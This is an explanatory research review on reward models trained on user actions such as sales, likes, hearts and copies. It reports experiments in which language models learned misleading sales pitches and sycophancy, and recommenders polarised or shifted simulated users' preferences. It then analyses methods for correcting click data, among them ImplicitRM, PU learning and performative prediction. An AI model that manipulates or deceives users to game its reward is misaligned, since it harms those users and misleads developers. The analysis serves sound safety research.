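Training usually increased such problems, but the increases were only weakly related to gains in sales or likes. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 40% while its sales hardly changed, and Llama won more likes with fewer invented figures. Some of the counts are also tiny. Each test used 1,024 items, so Qwen's 40% increase is from about 9 misleading pitches to 13. The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, come from two different training methods. The method that produced that sales gain raised misleading pitches by 5.7%.

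The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou used five checks, including ones for populist language and for encouraging dangerous acts. Across two models and two training methods, 18 of the 20 comparisons showed more harm. When they replaced the biographies with short demographic profiles, the gains in win rate were as large or larger on average, but only 13 of the 20 comparisons showed more harm. Populist language and misleading sales claims increased most consistently.

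Next, 38 real people chose between Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. They preferred the new pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This suggests that an advantage learned from simulated customers can carry over to real ones. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated the choices as independent even though each person made about 24 of them. The participants also only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and never found out whether they would have liked the product.

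### Recommenders that change their users

Researchers have used simulations to test whether a recommender would learn to make its users easier to please. Tests by Krueger and colleagues show that rewarding only immediate clicks doesn't reliably prevent this.

In one of their tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a full point. A learner that optimises only the current reward should never cooperate. But when the researchers regularly replaced the worst fifth of a group with copies of the best fifth, cooperation often spread, because learners that happened to cooperate had raised their own later rewards.

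Another learner cooperated without any such selection. It estimated the value of each move from the rewards it had received. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its rewards came from cooperating twice in a row, which earned 0, or defecting twice in a row, which earned −0.5. As a result, it could value cooperation about as highly as defection, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

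OpenAI made a similar selection when it chose a version of GPT-4o partly because users returned to it more often. Selecting models this way can favour delayed effects on users even if training rewards only immediate reactions.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in a simulated news service, where seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, so some drift was built in. Copying the most accurate recommenders made users' interests drift faster and further.

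Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that did count future rewards. It consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early political recommendations, so that they would click more often on later ones that matched their new views. They also explain why a log of clicks cannot fully describe a user. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

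A developer could try to predict such changes before releasing a recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on past choices to estimate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. The usual reward scores a user's choices by the user's current preferences. The paper adds scores for the same choices based on the user's original preferences and on the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

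| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| New reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender shifted users' preferences so far that their original selves would have got no value from what they now chose. The second avoided this, but engagement fell by 30%, which a company might not accept. Training the recommender on the estimated users instead of the true simulated ones gave similar results. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

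Developers have since trained chatbots on real users' reactions, including the hearts on Meta's chatbot and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in OpenAI's April 2025 update. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) continues the research on targeting and is about measuring and detecting manipulation of vulnerable users by language model assistants.

### Approval or propensity?

These experiments show that models can learn to exploit flawed feedback, but most of them can't show users becoming more likely to act. In the chatbot experiments, every simulated user rated every reply, and the ratings alone determined the chance that a conversation counted as a thumbs-up. Asking for a thumbs-up or ending on a friendly note therefore helped the chatbot only if it raised the rating. A high rating could reflect either a good opinion of the reply or a readiness to give high scores.

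In the therapy-talk and politics settings, the researchers told the simulated users to want encouragement or agreement, so the higher ratings most likely reflect approval, and the model's behavior is sycophancy. Users in the booking setting also approved, but only because they didn't know the booking had failed.

Action advice comes closest to the propensity channel. The rater's instructions described the user as emotional and said that ratings depended on how the user felt, so someone who had just enjoyed doing something risky could give an ordinary reply a higher rating. The chatbot would then have raised its score by changing the user's mood, much as an output can make people more willing to act on whatever they approve of. But a happy user may also sincerely like the reply more, and the experiment has no separate measure to distinguish the two.

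El and Zou's audience had to choose one of two messages, so training could only shift purchases, votes or likes from one message to the other, not increase their total. Both pitches described the same product, just as Upworthy's competing headlines led to the same article, so the winner didn't succeed by offering a better product. If a pitch won with a false claim, some of its buyers would presumably be disappointed, which corresponds to a higher e0. The experiment ended at the purchase and didn't measure whether buyers were disappointed.

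The recommender simulations are mainly about preference change, which alters what users approve of. In Krueger and colleagues' news service, a user's interest in a topic is the probability of clicking on it, so the simulation can't separate enjoyment from clicking. Carroll and colleagues gave their users true preferences, but assumed that the recommender's designers knew how preferences turn into choices. If a new recommender also made people more willing to click, their method could wrongly count this as a change in preferences. However, they found that moderate errors in the assumed rule did little damage to the estimates.

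The finding about targeting matters most for the propensity channel, because users also differ in how readily they act. Suppose that all users normally tap a heart on one reply in 1,000, but 2% of them would do so on one reply in ten if the chatbot asked. By asking only those users, the chatbot would almost triple its hearts, from 1,000 to about 2,980 per million replies, without improving its answers. The other 98% of users would never see a request. If a small model can separate two groups of users by their favourite colour, it should be even easier to identify the responsive users from a record of who has tapped hearts before.

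No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on simulated actions while recording approval separately, although a less prominent one may exist. In a simple design, the simulated user would first state privately whether the reply was good and then decide whether to tap a heart, and only the heart would count towards the reward. This could show whether a policy finds the propensity channel, but not how large the effect would be with real people, because the designers or the underlying language model would determine how readily the simulated users tap hearts.

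## Can approval be recovered from logged actions?

A developer may want to use a log of which responses users copied, recorded while the policy was fixed, to estimate how many users approved of each kind of response. Correcting the copy counts to reflect approval, or *debiasing* them, is simple if the developer already knows how often satisfied users copy each kind of response, but much harder if the developer has to estimate that from the same log.

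### Dividing by the propensity

*Inverse propensity weighting* divides each recorded action by the probability that a user who approves would take it. In the earlier invented example, users approve of 80% of a chatbot's responses, both to factual questions and in open conversation. Of the responses they approve of, they copy 50% of the factual answers but only 2% of the conversational replies. Out of 1,000 responses of each kind, the log therefore shows 400 copied answers and 16 copied replies. Each copied reply counts as 50 approvals, 49 of which the log doesn't show. The estimates are 400 / 0.5 = 800 approved answers and 16 / 0.02 = 800 approved replies, both correct.

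The correction is less reliable for rare actions. Chance typically shifts a count of 16 by about four, which moves the estimate by 200 approvals. The propensity also has to be accurate. If the developer thinks it is 1% when it is really 2%, the 16 copies become an impossible 1,600 approvals out of 1,000 replies. An estimate of 4% gives 400 approvals. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) shows that the bias is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where e is the true propensity and ê is the estimate, so halving the propensity produces twice as much error as doubling it.

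A reward model also needs examples of bad replies, but the uncopied replies include both good and bad ones. If the developer counts the 16 copies as 800 good replies but still counts all 984 uncopied replies as bad, estimated approval is 800 / 1,784, or 45%. The same method gives 57% for the factual answers. Bekker and colleagues correct for this by having each copy add 1/e good examples and remove 1/e − 1 bad ones. The 16 copies then add 800 good examples and remove 784 of the 984 bad ones, leaving 200 bad.

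Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?*, found the same flaw in search ranking. Existing methods gave extra weight to clicked results but treated unclicked results as irrelevant, including relevant ones that users never looked at. The paper proposes giving an unclicked result less weight if users were unlikely to have seen it.

### How a search engine can measure the propensity

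Joachims and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to correct click data for each result's position on the page. They assumed that users click a result only after looking at it, and that the chance of looking depends only on its position. In their simulations, this chance was 1/r for the result in position r, so a click on the tenth result counted ten times as much as a click on the first. They proved that the corrected score of a ranking is right on average if users have some chance of seeing every relevant result and the chances depend only on information in the log.

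They then measured the chance that users look at each position on a real search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one in a random position. Suppose that 30% of users click an article at the top and 6% click it in fifth place. The article is equally relevant in both places, so users must look at fifth place one-fifth as often as the top.

Joachims and colleagues trained one ranking system on about 7,200 weighted clicks and another on the same clicks without weights. In a live test that mixed results from both, the weighted system won on 95 queries and lost on 60, with 102 ties. In simulations, more data kept improving the weighted system but barely helped the unweighted one, because its errors came from bias, not chance. With little data, the unweighted system did better, since a few heavily weighted clicks could skew the weighted one.

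The swap works because it changes how likely users are to see an article without changing the article. A chatbot developer could try something similar by showing a copy button to a random half of users. If 12% of users copy an answer with the button and 6% copy it without, the button has doubled the propensity, but the developer still doesn't know the approval rate. It could be 60%, with the propensity rising from 10% to 20%, or 30%, with the propensity rising from 20% to 40%. Joachims and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that a position has the same effect on every article. For a chatbot, much of the propensity comes from the text of the answer, which the developer can't vary without changing the answer.

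### Positive and unlabeled data

A developer who can't measure the propensity has only positive-unlabeled data, with the copied responses as the known positives. PU learning, the study of such data, also covers cases like medical records, where a missing diagnosis doesn't show that a patient is healthy. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) reviews the assumptions that make learning possible.

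Most methods assume that the propensity is constant, meaning that users are equally likely to copy any response they approve of. If so, the copy rate is proportional to approval, and a model that predicts copying already ranks responses correctly by approval. To turn its predictions into approval rates, the developer divides them by the constant. If users copy 12% of all responses and a small survey shows that they approve of 60%, the constant is 20%.

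A weaker assumption lets the propensity depend on features in the data. For example, users are more likely to click an advertisement in a prominent position, and patients with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis. The weaker assumption is more realistic for chatbots, where users may copy a recipe much more readily than a joke. But unless the developer knows how the propensity depends on the features, they have to estimate both approval and propensity from the log.

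### ImplicitRM step by step

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to make both estimates from a log of copies. A language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Two small neural networks take this embedding as input, and one estimates approval (p) while the other estimates the propensity (e). Training changes only these two networks.

The method next estimates which of the copy model's four groups each case belongs to. A copied response must come from a user who approved and was disposed to act. For an uncopied response, Bayes' rule divides the probability among the other three groups. The last column shows the result when the current estimates are p = 0.6 and e = 0.2.

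| Group | Probability if there is no copy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves, not disposed to act | p(1 − e) / (1 − pe) | 54.5% |
| Disapproves, disposed to act | (1 − p)e / (1 − pe) | 9.1% |
| Disapproves, not disposed to act | (1 − p)(1 − e) / (1 − pe) | 36.4% |

These probabilities then serve as training labels. The approval network treats every copied response as approved and this uncopied one as 54.5% approved, so its loss for the uncopied response is

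−0.545 log p − 0.455 log(1 − p)

The propensity network treats every copied response as coming from someone disposed to act. It treats the uncopied one as 9.1% likely to come from such a person, which makes its loss

−0.091 log e − 0.909 log(1 − e)

In each round of training, the method calculates the group probabilities from the current estimates. It then holds them fixed while it updates both networks by a small step to reduce their losses.

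These estimates imply that users copy 12% of such responses. Suppose they actually copy 20%. The average label is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.545, or 64%, for approval and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.091, or 27%, for the propensity. Both estimates rise because the extra copies could be due to higher approval or a higher propensity. The rounds continue until the product of the two estimates matches the copy rate.

### Results on simulated feedback

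Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated responses. They split the ratings at the median into approved and disapproved, treated these labels as the true approval, and simulated which responses users copied. The ratings measured helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows R², the share of the variation in true approval that each method's predictions explain. The naive method treats every uncopied response as disapproved.

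| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Non-negative PU learning | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets. Inverse propensity weighting did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer and only slightly better on the other two, probably because this version still treated uncopied responses as bad. Non-negative PU learning, which assumes a constant propensity, achieved more than 80% of ImplicitRM's improvement over the naive method on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and 40% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

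ImplicitRM's correction helped most when users rarely copied the responses they approved of. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the naive method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of those responses and 0.10 when they copied 90%. Hearts on Meta's chatbot are far rarer than copies were in any setting of this test.

Wang and colleagues tested whether better reward models lead to safer chatbots by training two language models for 20 steps on the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Another language model judged whether their responses to harmful requests were safe. With ImplicitRM instead of the naive reward model, the share of safe responses from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 84% to 93% on the HarmBench test, from 90% to 97% on StrongReject and from 77% to 88% on WildGuardMix. A smaller Qwen3 model gained 6 to 9 percentage points.

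These are large improvements, but the simulation left out the case that matters most for the propensity channel, in which a response is both worse and easier to copy. It gave users a 100% chance of acting on an approved response and a 50% chance of acting on a disapproved one, then hid or restored copies of approved responses at random to reach a chosen copy rate. A disapproved response never produces a copy in this model, so the 50% has no effect on the data. All approved responses were equally likely to get a copy, so the propensity was constant. (If Wang and colleagues applied their formula before splitting the ratings in two, users would have been more likely to copy better responses, which is also harmless.)

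Wang and colleagues' ablations, which disabled one part of the method at a time, also make the source of the improvement less certain. One variant assumed that users never approved of a response they didn't copy, and another froze the propensity network. These changes lowered R² to 0.68 and 0.65, respectively, on PKU-SafeRLHF, and to 0.24 and 0.22 on HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the propensity must differ between responses, but freezing the network at a poor value would lower R² even if the true propensity were constant.

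One variant assumes that users copy every response they approve of. It therefore labels every uncopied response "disapproved", which makes its approval loss identical to the naive method's. Yet both variants did much better than the naive method on every dataset, so some of ImplicitRM's lead must come from something other than the correction, such as differences in tuning or in when training stopped.

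### Many explanations fit the same log

If users copy 12% of a certain kind of response, the log is equally consistent with 60% approval and a 20% propensity to copy responses they approve of, or with 30% approval and a 40% propensity. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) points out that the naive interpretation, 12% approval and a 100% propensity, also fits. More data would measure the 12% more precisely but would not favour any of these explanations.

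In statistical terms, p and e are not *identifiable*. Weng and Engelhard (2026) explain why in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* The likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, contains p and e only as a product, so it stays the same if one halves p and doubles e, or swaps the two functions.

Common sense can rule out a complete swap in some cases. If hearts appear on 0.1% of messages, users are unlikely to approve of only 0.2% of replies and tap a heart on half of those. But the split can also differ between kinds of response. For example, users may copy numbered steps more often because they are clearer or only because they are easier to copy.

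ImplicitRM cannot distinguish between such explanations. With estimates of p = 30% and e = 40%, an uncopied response has a 20.5% chance of being an approved one. If users copy 12% of responses, the average label for approval is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.205, or 30%, which matches the estimate of p. Training would therefore leave these estimates unchanged, as it would estimates of 60% and 20%. If both estimates started at 50% and could move freely, they would settle at 34.6% each, the square root of 12%, whatever the true values were. In practice, the networks' design and starting values influence which estimates they produce.

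Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's approval loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss one would calculate from users' true opinions. But the proof assumes that the group probabilities are already correct. Calculating them correctly requires the right p and e, and the proof doesn't show that training will find those values.

Weng and Engelhard's simulations show how badly this can go wrong. The simulated patients' records could end before a doctor diagnosed their illness, so some patients with no diagnosis were ill. Two features determined who was ill, and two others determined how soon they were diagnosed. Weng and Engelhard measured the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen ill patient above a healthy one. Random guessing would give 50%.

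| Method | Main simulation | Simulation with timing unrelated to the features |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone without a diagnosis as healthy | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Estimate illness and propensity from all four features | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Estimate propensity only from the features that affect it | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The method that used all four features for both estimates did worse than no correction. It scored 0.24, which means it ranked most pairs of patients backwards. Weng and Engelhard found that the propensity model had often learned to predict illness, leaving the illness model with the wrong task. ImplicitRM also gives both of its networks the same information. It performed well in its own tests, so this structure doesn't always fail, but a developer with only a log of copies couldn't tell whether it had failed.

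### Using features that affect only one factor

The method that succeeded in Weng and Engelhard's simulations was given the features that affected the propensity. Bekker and colleagues likewise require the propensity to depend on fewer features than approval does. In tests on eight datasets, they added four artificial features and made the propensity depend only on some or all of them. Their method, which alternates between two estimates much as ImplicitRM does, outperformed methods that assumed a constant propensity. It also estimated the propensities accurately on nearly all the datasets.

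For a chatbot, the developer might model the propensity to copy as depending on the user's device and past copying habits, and approval as depending on those and the response. This would correct for some people copying more than others. But it would also assume that the response doesn't affect the propensity, so it would count every copy due to attractive packaging as a sign of approval.

The developer could instead let the propensity depend only on formatting, such as boxes and numbered lists, but content affects it too. People copy a cover letter because they need to send it, while they may enjoy an explanation of why the sky is blue without having any use for a copy. An embedding mixes content and formatting, so the developer can't easily remove one and keep the other. Weng and Engelhard had a similar problem when they summarised the medical records of 33,137 children as 256 numbers and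 could not say which of these affected the timing of an autism diagnosis.

In that study, the model that did best also used the dates of diagnoses, which help because some children without a diagnosis will get one later. Dates would probably help much less with copying, since a satisfied user who doesn't copy an answer straight away will usually never copy it.

### Using responses that everyone approves of

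If a developer knew that every user approved of certain responses, the copy rate for those responses would equal the propensity. Bekker and Davis give the example of finding commercial web pages from an incomplete list. Any page with a "buy" button is commercial, so the share of such pages on the list shows how complete the list is. The developer would need responses known to be approved for every combination of the features that affect the propensity.

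Few chatbot responses please everyone. If the developer assumes that users approve of 100% of the best responses in a category when they actually approve of 90%, the estimated propensity will be 10% too low, and all approval estimates in that category will be about 11% too high. An error of that size might be acceptable, but the size can differ between categories. If the best replies to people in distress satisfy only 60% of them, the developer will overestimate approval in that category by two-thirds and wrongly conclude that these replies are as good as the best factual answers.

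The developer also needs to compare a well-packaged response with others that have the same packaging. If the developer knows that everyone approves of certain plain paragraphs, they can learn how readily users copy good paragraphs, but not how readily users copy good answers in a box with a copy button.

### Assuming the shape of the two functions

The two factors can also become identifiable if the developer assumes a particular formula for each. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that identification is possible when both p and e are logistic functions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability, though they call it "clearly impossible in general". It works in the logistic case because only one pair of logistic functions can produce a given product.

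Even then, we can't tell from the data which function is approval and which is propensity. Furmańczyk and colleagues settle this by assuming that the weights for approval are larger in total. Nothing about chatbots suggests this is true. Formatting could easily have a stronger effect on copying than quality has on approval.

The formula is also hard to justify. A logistic function can keep rising towards 100%, but real propensities may level off well below that because some people never copy anything. If the formula is wrong, the method will still divide the copy rate into two factors, but the division will reflect the formula. The developer can check whether the product of the factors fits the log, but not whether the division is right. The theorem does not cover ImplicitRM's neural networks, because they are more flexible than logistic functions of the embedding.

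### What the log can still show

If the propensity always rises with approval, a case that Bekker and Davis's survey covers, a developer who only needs to rank responses can use the copy rate. It puts responses in the right order, though it doesn't measure how many users approve.

The log also sets a lower limit on approval. If users copy only what they approve of, and 12% of them copy a response, at least 12% must approve of it. If the developer can also show that at most 30% of users who approve of a response copy it, approval must be at least 40%. For hearts, the lower limit from the log alone may be 0.1%, which rules out almost nothing.

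Even this limit weakens when users act without approving. If satisfied users copy 30% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%, a copy rate of 12% means that only 10% of users approve.

Ratings from randomly chosen users would provide the missing information. Ignoring copies by dissatisfied users, dividing a category's copy rate by its surveyed approval rate gives satisfied users' average propensity to copy in that category. The developer would need enough ratings to do this for every feature of a response that affects copying, including features nobody has thought to check.

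## Does the correction survive a policy that changes the propensity?

Suppose the developer in the copying example knows from a survey that users approve of 60% of the starting policy's answers. Users copy 12% of all answers, so the propensity to act is 0.20, and dividing the copy rate by 0.20 gives the right approval rate. The developer then trains the chatbot further and applies the same correction to the new copy rate. As before, policy A gives better answers and policy B packages its answers for copying.

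| Policy | Copy rate | Corrected figure (copy rate / 0.20) | True approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.120 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A: better answers | 0.132 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| B: answers packaged for copying | 0.162 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Under policy B, the corrected estimate of approval rises from 60% to 81%, but actual approval falls to 54%. B's packaging raised the propensity to 0.30, and the developer divided by the old, lower value. A change in the propensity to act caused by training or replacing the policy is called a *policy-induced propensity shift*.

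The corrected figure is p × e/ê, where ê is the estimated propensity. When ê is the same for every answer, the correction multiplies every reward by the same number, so training favours B exactly as it did with raw copies. The developer is also more likely to believe the result, because it is now labelled "approval". An estimate above 100% would reveal the mistake, but with true approval at 54%, that happens only when e exceeds 0.37.

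A better correction would use a separate propensity for each kind of answer, such as 0.30 for packaged answers and 0.20 for the rest, and would rate B correctly at 54%. Even this correction can fail for three reasons. The new policy may write answers unlike any in the log, so the developer has no good estimate of their propensity. Users may become more or less likely to copy the same answer. Training may also favour answers whose propensity the developer underestimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

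### Answers unlike those in the log

Suppose the starting policy put only computer commands in boxes, and satisfied users copied 50% of them. It gave advice about difficult conversations in plain text, and satisfied users copied 5% of it. The new policy also puts advice in boxes, as ready-made messages to send, and satisfied users copy 10% of these. The old log contains no boxed advice, so the developer can't get the 10% rate from it. If the developer uses the 5% rate for plain-text advice instead, estimated approval of the boxed advice will be twice the true value. If the developer uses the 50% rate for boxed commands, the estimate will be a fifth of the true value.

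The closest research on this problem is about search engines. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied *two-tower models*, which companies such as Airbnb and Yandex have used to correct click data. One neural network, the relevance tower, scores how well a result fits the query. The other, the bias tower, scores the effect of context, such as the result's position on the page. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability. After training, the search engine ranks results by the relevance score alone. Hager and colleagues investigated why earlier studies had found that these models got worse as the search engine that collected the clicks got better.

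A good search engine may always show a given result in the same position. If the results in second place never appear anywhere else, the data can't separate their relevance from the effect of their position, because adding any amount to their relevance scores and subtracting it from the score for second place leaves every predicted click unchanged. Showing the same result in two positions removes this ambiguity between them. Not every pair of positions needs a shared result, as long as a chain of shared results connects them all. Similar results can also link positions if the relevance tower gives them similar scores.

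The *logging policy*, which was running when the data were collected, can also matter when the two scores are separable. Hager and colleagues prove that it has no effect when the model can reproduce users' true click probabilities. If the model can't, and its errors are related to where the search engine places results, training will shift the position scores to compensate. For example, the search engine may have put certain results first based on information that the new model lacks. The model may then attribute some of those results' extra clicks to their position.

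They tested this with a million simulated search sessions, based on queries from Bing. Models that matched the simulated users' behavior recovered the position effects correctly, even from the strongest search engine's rankings. Three kinds of mismatched model got them wrong, and their errors grew as the rankings became less random. The same happened with a search engine that put the worst results first, so the problem comes from systematic placement, not from good ranking.

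Hager and colleagues also tried weighting each record by the inverse of the probability that the search engine shows that result in that position. If a result appears first 90% of the time and fifth 10% of the time, each record from fifth place counts nine times as much as one from first place. When the rankings had some randomness, this made the estimates the same whichever search engine had collected the data, but the error from the mismatch itself remained. Without randomness, the weighting didn't help, because it can't make up for placements that never occur.

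For a chatbot, the equivalent of moving a result is presenting the same content differently. Answers vary in many ways at once, including length, lists, boxes, tone and closing questions, so the log needs overlap across many combinations. Hager and colleagues point out that just five positions, three content types and two devices make 30 combinations. Training on whether users copy answers also makes the next log less informative, because once the policy puts nearly every answer in a box, few plain answers remain for comparison.

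Search is also the easier case because moving a result up the page leaves its text unchanged. The experiments estimated position effects from a fixed log and did not deploy a new ranking or one that could rewrite the results to attract clicks.

### Users who change their habits

Users can also start to treat the same answer differently. After weeks with a chatbot that puts everything in boxes, some may copy by habit, while others may tire of the boxes and ignore them. Upworthy's falling click rates are probably an example of similar fatigue. Either way, a correction that was accurate in January may be wrong in June, even for answers that haven't changed.

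*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found signs of such a change on X's Community Notes, where volunteers rate fact-checking notes that other users have written. After X introduced a rule that scores raters by whether their ratings match a note's eventual status, the share of raters whose ratings aligned with the majority group rose from 58.4% to 63.1%. Long-standing raters also shifted by a different amount from newer ones, which the paper takes as further evidence that people began to rate strategically. X didn't randomly choose which raters the rule applied to, so other events could explain part of the shift. The rule also changed what raters gained from a rating, whereas a chatbot would have to change users' habits through its answers.

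Users may also deliberately click less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who notice that recommended articles are changing their opinions and click less often to limit the effect. The model assumes that users enjoy an article more the closer it is to their current opinion, so a user whose opinion has moved towards the recommended articles enjoys them more but may click on fewer of them. A developer who assumes a fixed propensity would conclude from the falling clicks that the articles had got worse. The paper uses mathematics and simulations, not data on real users.

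### What retraining converges to

A natural response is to retrain the reward model on the new policy's data, train the policy again, and repeat until nothing changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of this process. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

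"Performative Prediction" distinguishes between stable and optimal models. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data its own use would produce. Retraining converges to a stable model if the training loss has a suitable shape and the data change only slightly when the model does. Otherwise, it may never converge. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together.

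A coin toss shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time if the prediction is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the true chance. The stable prediction is 62.5%, because the coin then lands heads exactly 62.5% of the time. The optimal prediction is 66.7%, although the true chance is then only 63.3%. It has a slightly lower average squared error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. (Perdomo and colleagues give the general formulas, and these numbers are one case.)

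Neither goal includes approval. If the developer retrains the reward model on policy B's log, the model will correctly predict that users copy 16.2% of B's answers. If no other way of writing gets more copies, the policy won't change. The process has converged with approval at 54%, and the developer knows only that the reward model predicts copying well for the current policy.

Convergence may also be common, which would make it weak evidence that a system works well. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning algorithm reaches stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model, no matter how the data respond to the algorithm. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory of performative prediction to policies that change their own rewards, and shows that repeated training converges if the changes are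 smooth enough.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that such methods stop at a stable policy when a better one exists, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward in the environment it creates. If copies are the reward, finding that policy could make things worse. The optimal policy would be the one that got the most copies after users had adapted to it, so teaching users to copy by habit would increase its reward.

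Perdomo and colleagues need the model's influence to be small, but Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more encouraging result. In one of Hardt's examples, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Hardt writes the average watch time as

s + β × (predicted watch time)

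where s is the part that doesn't depend on the model and β is the strength of the feedback. When β is below 1 and not too negative, repeated retraining converges to a prediction of s / (1 − β). If β is the same for every video, the feedback inflates all predictions in proportion and leaves their order intact. A penalty on large predictions extends the result to stronger feedback.

The order can change when β differs between videos, as Hardt also shows. Suppose one video has s = 6 minutes and β = 0.2, and another has s = 5 minutes and β = 0.5. The predictions converge to 7.5 and 10 minutes, so the video whose own signal is weaker gets the higher prediction. Copying could behave like this if the chatbot's habits make users much more likely to copy some kinds of answer than others.

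Even with equal feedback, s is the stable part of the *recorded action*. Hardt suggests that for videos it might represent quality, but a misleading thumbnail could also raise it. For a boxed answer, s already includes the copies that the box attracts, so retraining can converge to p × e without separating p from e. The theorem also requires that every kind of output the new model produces had some chance of appearing before, so it doesn't cover entirely new tricks. If users' responses keep changing, retraining need not converge to one set of predictions. If new tricks and user boredom alternate in a regular cycle, the predictions could cycle too.

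### Selecting for underestimated propensities

Training can go wrong even if users haven't changed, the log covers every kind of answer, and the developer's estimates of the propensity are correct on average. This is because training doesn't choose answers at random. In this invented example, satisfied users copy each of the three versions of an answer 20% of the time, and the errors in the developer's estimates cancel out.

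| Version | True approval | Copy rate | Estimated propensity | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Numbered steps | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Short summary | 0.55 | 0.110 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

Training favours the short summary, the worst of the three, because the developer underestimated its propensity and therefore overestimated its approval. With different random errors, training would have favoured another version, but the winner's score would usually still have been too high.

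The gap grows with the number of versions. Suppose the logarithm of true approval has a standard deviation of 0.1 across versions, the logarithm of the estimated propensity has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and average approval is about 60%. The version with the highest estimate out of 25 will typically have an estimated approval of about 93% and a true approval of about 66%. True approval still improves because the errors are independent of quality. It would fall if the versions with underestimated propensities tended to be worse, as with policy B.

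Reinforcement learning can turn a modest reward error into a large change in behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which studies how annotators' states affect reward models, gives a formula for this. If an error adds Δr to the difference in reward between two responses, fully training the policy multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

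Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.05 and the policy can answer in the style of A or B. Rewarding true approval (0.66 against 0.54) would multiply the odds of an A-style answer by about 11. Rewarding the corrected figures (0.66 against 0.81) would multiply the odds of a B-style answer by about 20. A stronger penalty would reduce both effects, so it would also slow real improvement.

*CharacterFlywheel* found that a model of user actions can be accurate on existing outputs and still be a poor training target. Its models predicting whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up agreed closely with its main reward model about which chatbot versions were better. But the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over clarifying questions, and users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The developers judged these models too easy to exploit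 in reinforcement learning, so they used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses.

### Subtracting the effect of a title

Another approach is to estimate how much of an action comes from packaging and remove that part. *Clicks can be Cheating* does this for recommended videos and news. It divides an item's features into those people see before clicking, such as the title or cover, and those they see afterwards, such as the video itself.

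Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Conventional recommenders combine all of an item's features into one description, which then determines the predicted click:

title and content → item description → click

The new graph adds a direct arrow from title to click, because a title can attract people regardless of the content behind it. The recommender learns two scores from past clicks, one based on all the features and one based only on the title. It multiplies the first by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the second. It then removes the direct effect by subtracting the score that an item with the same title and otherwise average features would get.

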